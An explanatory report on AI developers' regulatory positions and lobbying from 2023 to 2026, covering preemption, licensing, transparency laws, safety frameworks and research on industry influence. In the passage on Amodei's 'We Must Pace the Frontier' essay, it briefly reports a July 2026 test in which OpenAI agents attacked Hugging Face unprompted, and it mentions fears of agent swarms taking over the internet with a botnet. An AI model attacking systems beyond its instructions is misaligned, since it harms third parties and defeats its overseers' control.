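# How AI Developers' Positions on Safety and Regulation Affect the Policy Debate, and How They Are Received

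## What AI developers have asked governments to do

Companies that build AI systems also take part in writing the rules for them by publishing proposals, testifying before legislatures, answering government consultations, endorsing or opposing bills, and employing lobbyists. Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available, are the most closely watched. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; Microsoft; and Elon Musk's xAI.

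AI developers know the technology better than most officials do, and they will be subject to the rules that result. Their knowledge helps them influence which problems and remedies lawmakers consider, a process called agenda-setting. But listeners may give their claims less weight because they stand to gain from the outcome, which is known as source discounting. A company can try to regain credibility with a costly signal, an act that would be too damaging to its own interests if it did not mean what it said.

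The companies' requests have changed a lot since 2023, and not always in one direction. OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023, asked the White House for protection from state laws in 2025, and asked for mandatory national rules in 2026. Anthropic argued for disclosure laws in 2025 and by the end of 2026 wanted a legal limit on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Meta has mostly argued against new regulatory burdens, especially on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

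### Positions, lobbying and voluntary commitments

A policy position is a public statement by a company for or against a rule, a bill or a kind of regulation. Lobbying is direct contact with officials to influence a decision, whether or not the company's position is public. Companies often do both. In the post *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), set out what the company wanted from a federal law and mentioned conversations with many of the congressional leaders working on one. In private conversations like these, a company may ask for the same thing it asks for publicly, or for something narrower. Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, in the United States often through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money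 to candidates.

A voluntary commitment is a promise about the company's own conduct. It places no duty on competitors, and the company can usually withdraw it. Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on what risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is a joint voluntary commitment. According to NDTV Profit's September 2026 report, *'Robust Internal Control'*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and no court can enforce it.

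Much of the American argument concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter. A federal law can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. Lehane describes California's SB 53 as establishing the core duty of frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, and Illinois's SB 315 as adding independent verification of key disclosures. If Congress copied the California duties into federal law, Illinois could keep its verification requirement under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. With a ceiling, developers in Illinois would therefore face a weaker rule than before Congress acted.

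A company that asks for a federal law may be asking for more regulation or less, depending on which state laws the federal law would preempt. The draft Great American AI Act of 2026 combined frontier safety rules with preemption of state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged the bill as written to be worse than no law because it would have overridden so many state AI laws.

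### OpenAI: licences, preemption and mandatory rules

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that government should license the most powerful AI systems. He proposed a US or global agency to do this, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The agency could also revoke licences. His written testimony, quoted in VICE's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, suggested licensing or registration for the "development and release of AI models above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Six days later, OpenAI went further and argued for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That month, Brad Smith, president of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, also called for licences for highly capable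 models in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*.

Less than two years later, OpenAI wanted something very different. When the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) asked for a partnership between government and companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would share information about their models and about risks, and in return they would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. State legislatures had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and Lehane argued that a patchwork of laws would slow American companies down. He said China would gain from the delay, since states could enforce their rules more easily against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, and he cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence of how narrow the American lead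 was.

The figure of 781 covers all kinds of AI bills, while the preemption clause mentions only rules for frontier model security, with California's failed SB 1047 as its example. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) nevertheless warned that federal preemption could eliminate all the pending bills at once. The number actually preempted would have depended on wording that Congress had yet to write. Google made a similar request in the same consultation, calling for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", as quoted by TechTarget.

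OpenAI changed its position again in 2026. In early June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which treats the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation for a federal law. The blueprint also proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to add requirements to SB 53.

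The plainest statement came on September 9, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for mandatory national regulation tied to what models can do, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessment, standards for AI auditors, companion chatbots for minors and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills. Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

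Lehane's post mixes requests with promises, and press accounts have sometimes confused the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, as something OpenAI wanted from the law. Lehane's post describes that gate as a step OpenAI had taken itself for its Astra model. He did ask government to require, among other things, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt notice to any organisation whose security controls a model has breached.

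OpenAI has called for a single national standard in both its later positions. In July 2026 Lehane was still warning of "chaos at the state level" and arguing that states should leave technical reviews and national security to federal experts. The company has changed its position on what the national standard should contain, and on whether state laws are an obstacle to it or a route towards it. But it has not fully returned to its 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. Such an agency could refuse a licence, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the federal evaluator in the June blueprint cannot block a deployment.

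### Anthropic: disclosure, testing and a speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and compared them to cars and aeroplanes. Anthropic then asked for less, backing transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. It supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In January 2026, Amodei was still describing transparency legislation as the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had chosen this approach because nobody could say in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

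By June he thought the risks had arrived. His main evidence was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had shown that frontier models threaten cybersecurity. He now wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release.

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical incidents to a government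 agency within 15 days, and engage an independent evaluator.

Anthropic was less definite about the power to stop a model. It offered several options, some of them mild. In one, the agency could prohibit further releases itself. In another, it would have to sue, and a further safeguard would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic was firmer on state law. It said Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and then only for the functions that regime covers. The American Bazaar (2026) noted that Anthropic made this request as President Trump was urging Congress to supersede state AI rules.

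Amodei changed his position again on September 12, the date of Nolan's (2026) report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Two developments changed his view. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without instructions to do so. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

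His plan had three parts:

- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, who check whether the company keeps to its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that coordinate in this way may break competition law, so the plan would need an antitrust waiver from the US government, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains.
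- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify them.

The September essay was mostly about what companies and governments might coordinate. Its sequel of November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News give detailed accounts of the five principles, which would apply to frontier companies only:

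1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. The law would extend Anthropic's own commitment to all frontier companies, on the model of bank supervision.
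4. A speed limit on self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Pacing by capability. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passes a set level of capability without matching safety measures. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would leave the levels to an agency such as CAISI and proposes no figures.

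The waiting period is the most novel of these. Amodei wants it to give human researchers time to study a model before the model helps build its successor. Anthropic has begun applying a 14-day version to itself, which Amodei concedes is far shorter than the period he wants in law.

On preemption, Amodei wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter thezvi. He also argued that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. This is hard to reconcile with an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October and that, according to Diario TI, would have overridden state laws. Some legislators found even Amodei's essay too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI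 too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a rival plan for limiting superintelligence. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives government no specific role. Lehane had written in September that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. The plan does not necessarily contradict him, but its emphasis is different.

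### Google, Meta and xAI

The other developers have asked for less, or in less detail. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His support is compatible with Google's 2025 request, because a single federal law could both slow frontier AI development and override state rules.

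In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open-weight models spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies, and that restricting access to them would not keep them from China. A year later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said it went far beyond the EU's AI Act and would throttle frontier AI in Europe.

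xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and called other parts of the European rules harmful to innovation. Musk has been friendlier to safety rules than most of his competitors: in August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047. He answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that he outlined no policy of his own.

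| Date | Company | Request or position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | A US or global agency to license the most powerful models | PBS |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | An international authority to inspect and restrict the most capable systems | Pillsbury |
| May 2023 | Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models | Smith's blueprint |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Safety tests before release | Amodei's Senate testimony |
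| July 2024 | Meta | Freedom to publish open-weight models | Zuckerberg's essay |
| Aug. 2024 | xAI | Musk backs California's SB 1047 | Musk's public statement |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal partnership, preemption of state frontier rules | Lehane |
| March 2025 | Google | Preemption of state frontier rules | TechTarget |
| July 2025 | Meta | Rejects the EU code of practice | Kaplan's statement |
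| July 2025 | xAI | Accepts only the EU code's safety and security chapter | xAI's statement |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Transparency laws in the states and a federal transparency standard | Amodei |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Federal framework built on state laws, stronger CAISI | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory testing, power to block models, narrow preemption at most | Anthropic |
| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI | Additional rules in California's SB 53 | Fortune |
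| Sept. 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules, four more California bills | Lehane |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, coordinated slowing of the frontier | Amodei |
| Sept. 2026 | Google | Hassabis supports Amodei's proposal | Alberto |
| Sept. 2026 | xAI | Musk supports pacing, without a specific policy | Outlook India |
| Nov. 2026 | Anthropic | Five principles for legislation, 60 to 90 day wait, federal floor | Diario TI |

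OpenAI changed its position most sharply, moving away from binding rules by 2025 and back towards them in 2026. Anthropic scaled back its requests from testing to transparency, and has asked for more at each step since. Both companies attribute their 2026 changes to how quickly models improved. Lehane gave different reasons for OpenAI's earlier shift, competition with China and the burden of state laws, and he still raises both in his 2026 posts. Google, Meta and xAI have changed the emphasis of their statements but have made no comparable reversal.

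### Two theories of what regulation does

Amodei calls Anthropic's theory the "Race to the Top". A company that builds frontier models carefully and succeeds commercially shows that the two are compatible, and others then copy its practices, partly because they compete for the same people. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure, and regulation binds companies that do not follow the example. Altman's pledge to match the commitment on embedded evaluators fits the theory, although Mowshowitz writes that neither company has yet given evaluators the full access it promised. Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates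 the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that if the practices at the "top" are still inadequate, they do not justify a faster race towards more powerful AI, especially as a company can set an example from second place.

Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and many technology investors instead expect heavy rules to delay useful technology and protect the leading companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives who call for rules would profit from a government-protected cartel. Getting a licence takes lawyers and months of work, which a large company can manage but a small one may not. After Altman's testimony, the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt told the Washington Examiner that licensing could also be immensely limiting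 for open-source developers. Economists call it raising rivals' costs when a company gains from a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself, and regulatory capture when regulation serves the industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Amodei and Lehane reply that their rules would exempt smaller companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, still objects, saying in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that frontier-only rules let the incumbents write the terms and then keep others out. The opponents of heavy rules also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that a limit on the pace of development would slow, and venture investors own start-ups that hope to catch up with the leaders.

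## How a developer's view of the problem reaches lawmakers

Agenda-setting by AI developers begins with something a company knows about its models that officials do not. The company describes it as a particular kind of problem, such as a security threat or a race with China, and supplies evidence and experts to support that description. Officials may then start to use the company's terms in hearings, guidance and draft laws.

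When Amodei used Claude Mythos Preview to argue for mandatory testing, his argument followed this path at least as far as the third step. Officials who wanted to check his claim about the model needed access to it, and Anthropic controlled that access.

Such influence can be harmless or even useful, because the company may be right about the danger and officials may have no better source. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good law that companies asked for does not qualify.

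### What companies know and how they describe it

Developers have the most detailed information about what their models can do, what data went into them and what went wrong in testing. Policymakers who recognise how little they know turn to experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the large technology companies providing the expertise have a stake in the outcome. Several of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 described companies withholding information. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers still released such details. Companies also said little about their training data, or claimed not to know about working conditions at the firms that supplied it. One interviewee described how a company can pick out examples of responsible use to suggest that government has little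 need to intervene.

The same model can be described as a security risk, a national asset or an ordinary product, and each description suggests a different policy. Interviewees said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States could win an arms race with China, or defended open-source models as a source of economic growth. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* similarly reports that the dominant narratives in the material it examined were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

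Companies can also draw attention to some uses of AI and away from others. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on text and image generators lets policing, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. When someone raises such a use, the researcher said, developers reply that it has nothing to do with them and that lawmakers should regulate it elsewhere. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to. A British policy expert worried that technical debates turn a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a matter for specialists.

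Developers' documents give some idea of which problems they put first. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documentation of seven model families from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on different risks. Developers regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content, false information and malicious use, and in the last two years they paid more attention to cyberattacks and to biological and other weapons. They said far less about addiction to chatbots or deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. Academic researchers had similar priorities. Only 10 of some 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with such cognitive and mental health risks.

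Chalkidis and Søgaard did not study lawmakers, but they suggest that regulation partly shapes developers' priorities, since companies prioritize harms that regulation already covers. Lawmakers can still take up a risk that developers neglect, as California's bill on companion chatbots for minors shows.

### Hearings, briefings, research and hiring

Hearings let companies present their views to lawmakers in public. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license companies such as his own. Expertise and self-interest are hard to separate in such testimony. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed useful information with points that suited their new employer. Executives also benefit from their standing, because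 some politicians like to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it.

Much of the contact takes place in private, at dinners, meetings and informational events. One interviewee said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. Another said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations are useful to companies because officials may take an association's position for the consensus of a whole industry, even if its largest members mostly decided it.

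Governments sometimes invite executives to help shape policy. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays a New York Times report that the administration was discussing a working group of technology executives and officials to examine oversight procedures for AI. The ideas included government review of powerful models before release, which Trump's officials had once mocked. Seats in the group would let companies help design the procedures, though nothing in the account shows that companies changed the administration's mind.

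Research funding works more slowly. University laboratories often depend on companies for money and for the computing power that large models require, which favours research that is useful to those companies. Companies do not need to pay scholars to change their minds because, as the former staffer pointed out, they can find scholars who already agree with them and support their work, for example with a professorship or a seat on an advisory board. Each scholar may be sincere, but lawmakers will hear more from the ones with funding.

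Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to make AI rules more compatible across jurisdictions. Two Microsoft employees sat on the project's advisory group. The study describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented and convoluted, and Google had made a similar complaint about state rules to the White House earlier that year. The paper discloses the funding, declares no conflicts of interest and says that the findings are the researchers' own. It also covers much more than preemption. Google may have funded the study because it liked the topic, without influencing the content. Even so, Google and the research centre are not entirely separate sources for a legislator who hears about fragmentation from both.

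Companies also hire former officials, who know both the subject and the people still in government. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from regulatory requirements. Companies have also helped fund technical staff in congressional offices. The former staffer said that such expertise sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could mean weaker laws or better-informed ones. The experts disagreed about how much moves from government to industry mattered in AI at the time, though some expected them to matter more once rules were in force.

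The last step, in which officials adopt a company's terms, is the hardest to observe. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives an example from Europe. Anthropic uses the name Constitutional AI for a training method in which AI systems check a model's answers against written principles. The European Parliament's archives unit described this method in the language of compliance, writing that it "ensures" that the AI follows constitutional rules. This wording makes a training technique sound like a legal guarantee. However, the archives unit does not draft AI law.

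In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed agreements on research and testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of the industry, took the agreements as proof that companies had persuaded government to let industry expertise lead. A simpler explanation is that an agency cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

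### What the expert interviews can establish

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, to academics and researchers, and to people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four interviews in Europe and Britain. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time. The interviewees most often named these six:

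| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promote particular problems, standards and measures of harm |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials privately or at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, supply computing power, support like-minded scholars |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Rely on technical reputation and social prestige |
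| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content, co-host media events |

These are counts of interviews in which an expert considered a channel important. An expert could see agenda-setting on the list and agree that it mattered without showing that it had changed any official's position. Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because most information about industry influence is private and political influence is difficult to measure. They found their experts through lists, searches and referrals, so the figure of 15 out of 17 cannot be generalized to all AI policy experts.

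Many interviewees also work for organisations that compete with companies for lawmakers' attention, which may affect how powerful the companies look to them. A developer's own staff might have described the same meetings as officials asking them for help. The interviews are therefore evidence only of perceived influence. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

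### Public comments and their effect

Written comments to federal agencies leave a public record, so researchers can study them directly. Under the American notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Agencies also request information earlier in the process. OpenAI and Google made their 2025 preemption proposals in response to one such request, for the AI Action Plan.

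In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used this record to examine a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control over regulatory decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related dockets (the public files on proposed rules and requests for information) from 10 federal agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates and supplementary attachments left 2,664. With the help of a language model, they extracted the sources each comment cited and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They measured evidence by the number of citations, adjusted for comment length and for repeat comments from the same organisation.

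Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, with universities citing roughly eight times as many as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suspect that firms and their trade associations divide the work.

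Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, because an earlier study had found this in food companies' submissions on public health, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of the commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 organisations, including civil society groups, companies and universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. They also remark that businesses' sparse citations are inconsistent with their calls for evidence-based policy.

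The result offers only limited reassurance about frontier developers, because the business category includes every kind of firm and its averages do not describe OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. Tran and colleagues also do not know what the cited websites contain, so a developer that linked to a technical report on its own site could appear to be citing an informal source. More importantly, a developer's main advantage is its unpublished knowledge. A company that described the results of an internal test might tell an agency more than a university that cited fifty sources, but the description would not add to the company's citation count.

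Tran and colleagues also could not measure the effect of the comments on regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. The evidence on that question comes from older research on other industries. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared what commenters asked for with how the final rules changed, using more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies moved their rules in the direction businesses wanted, and did so more when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Yackee and Yackee found no comparable response to other groups.

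Two earlier studies that Tran and colleagues discuss, however, found little sign of disproportionate business influence. More recently, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, especially those of well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule against a legal challenge. If Yackee and Yackee's finding holds for AI, businesses have influence despite citing less, and that influence probably comes from outside the comments, for instance from earlier meetings or the agency's need for their cooperation.

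### Safety language as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argue that a company's safety language can hold regulation back. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding the costs of existing law and changing the law to reduce those costs. Companies change the law mainly by lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical practices can serve the same purpose. One of their cases concerns evaluations, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do and how dangerous it is.

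In their frontier safety frameworks, developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but when they write to governments, they describe the same science as young. OpenAI told a federal agency in 2023 that risk evaluation was still "nascent" and that government should help it mature. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Developers also fund research on evaluations, which makes both the tests and the voluntary frameworks that depend on them more credible. According to Yew and Judge, these arguments reinforce each other and keep voluntary commitments as a substitute for binding rules. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) raises a related concern that safety talk gives exploitative and harmful AI "a veneer of safety".

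The best reply is that developers may have been right on both counts. A test can be good enough for a company deciding when to add a safeguard and still too unreliable to write into a statute, because a company can revise its own policy in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. Yew and Judge's argument is consistent with this. They claim only that safety techniques can have a second function that companies do not advertise, not that the techniques are ineffective or that companies necessarily misdescribe them.

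Anthropic asked for compulsory testing in June 2026, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September. If immaturity had been only a pretext, developers would have had good reason to keep citing it instead. Yew and Judge could answer that by then the companies had had several more years of mostly voluntary commitments, and that the new rules would also be based on evaluations, a field in which developers have most of the expertise. The requests are therefore some evidence against the idea that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to postpone binding rules indefinitely, but the companies may still have welcomed the delay.

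Many opponents of regulation do not use safety language. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes lobbying by Andreessen, IBM and Meta, and quotes Andreessen calling "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" the enemy. IBM's lobbyist warned of regulatory over-reach. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of the industry fought hard against even the narrow requirements of California's proposed SB 1047. The University of Edinburgh also reports that innovation and red tape were the dominant themes, so the argument that the science is immature is probably secondary and used mostly by companies that accept regulation in principle.

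### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics go further and say that warnings about human extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. A developer would benefit if lawmakers spent their time on hypothetical future models and left its current products alone. If the critics are right, people who hear more about extinction should become less concerned about present harms, which researchers can test.

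The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, then ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In all three experiments, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

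This is good evidence that such warnings do not distract citizens, at least in the short term. But while a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, a legislative committee has limited staff and can hold only so many hearings and take up only a few bills. A legislator could remain just as worried about discrimination and still hold the next hearing on extinction. Legislators may also hear the argument many times from executives they know, who also propose a remedy, while the survey participants saw only a few headlines. Researchers would have to compare the subjects of hearings and bills before and after such warnings became common to find out whether crowding out occurs in legislatures.

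American lawmakers still address AI's present harms. In 2024, a year after Altman's testimony, Colorado passed a law that requires AI developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Faveri and colleagues call it the first comprehensive state AI law to apply to the private sector. Colorado might have passed it sooner, or other states might have followed, if nobody had been talking about extinction, but there is no direct evidence of that.

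## How company safety policies become legal text

Developers' influence on legislation is easiest to trace when lawmakers reuse something developers wrote first. Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs as voluntary policies in 2023, and California has required the largest developers to have one since January 2026.

### From the first frameworks to SB 53

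METR (then ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models, helped the companies develop the idea behind their safety policies. A developer would state in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. It rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, and allowed a release only if the model rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

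Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. In 2025 the practice entered law in two places. The European Union's AI Act already required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the EU's Code of Practice set out how they could comply. California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish a framework.

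| | Company frameworks (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A policy the company writes for itself | Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework |
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets the point at which risks "would be deemed intolerable" | The company sets its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" | The company describes the thresholds it uses |
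| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Review safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" |
| Outside assessment | Limited | Consider it "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe any use of third parties |
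| Incident reports to government | None | None | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic procedure is the same in all four columns, and in each the developer sets the thresholds. Neither California nor the experts who drafted the EU Code replaced the companies' own limits with a fixed limit.

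California's main addition was to make safety frameworks legally binding. A developer must write one even if it never wanted to, and can face a civil penalty for breaking the framework it publishes. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists further duties in the bill, including confidential reports of internal risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. The EU Code's substantive requirements are stricter than SB 53's. It requires every signatory to assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and normally requires an independent evaluation.

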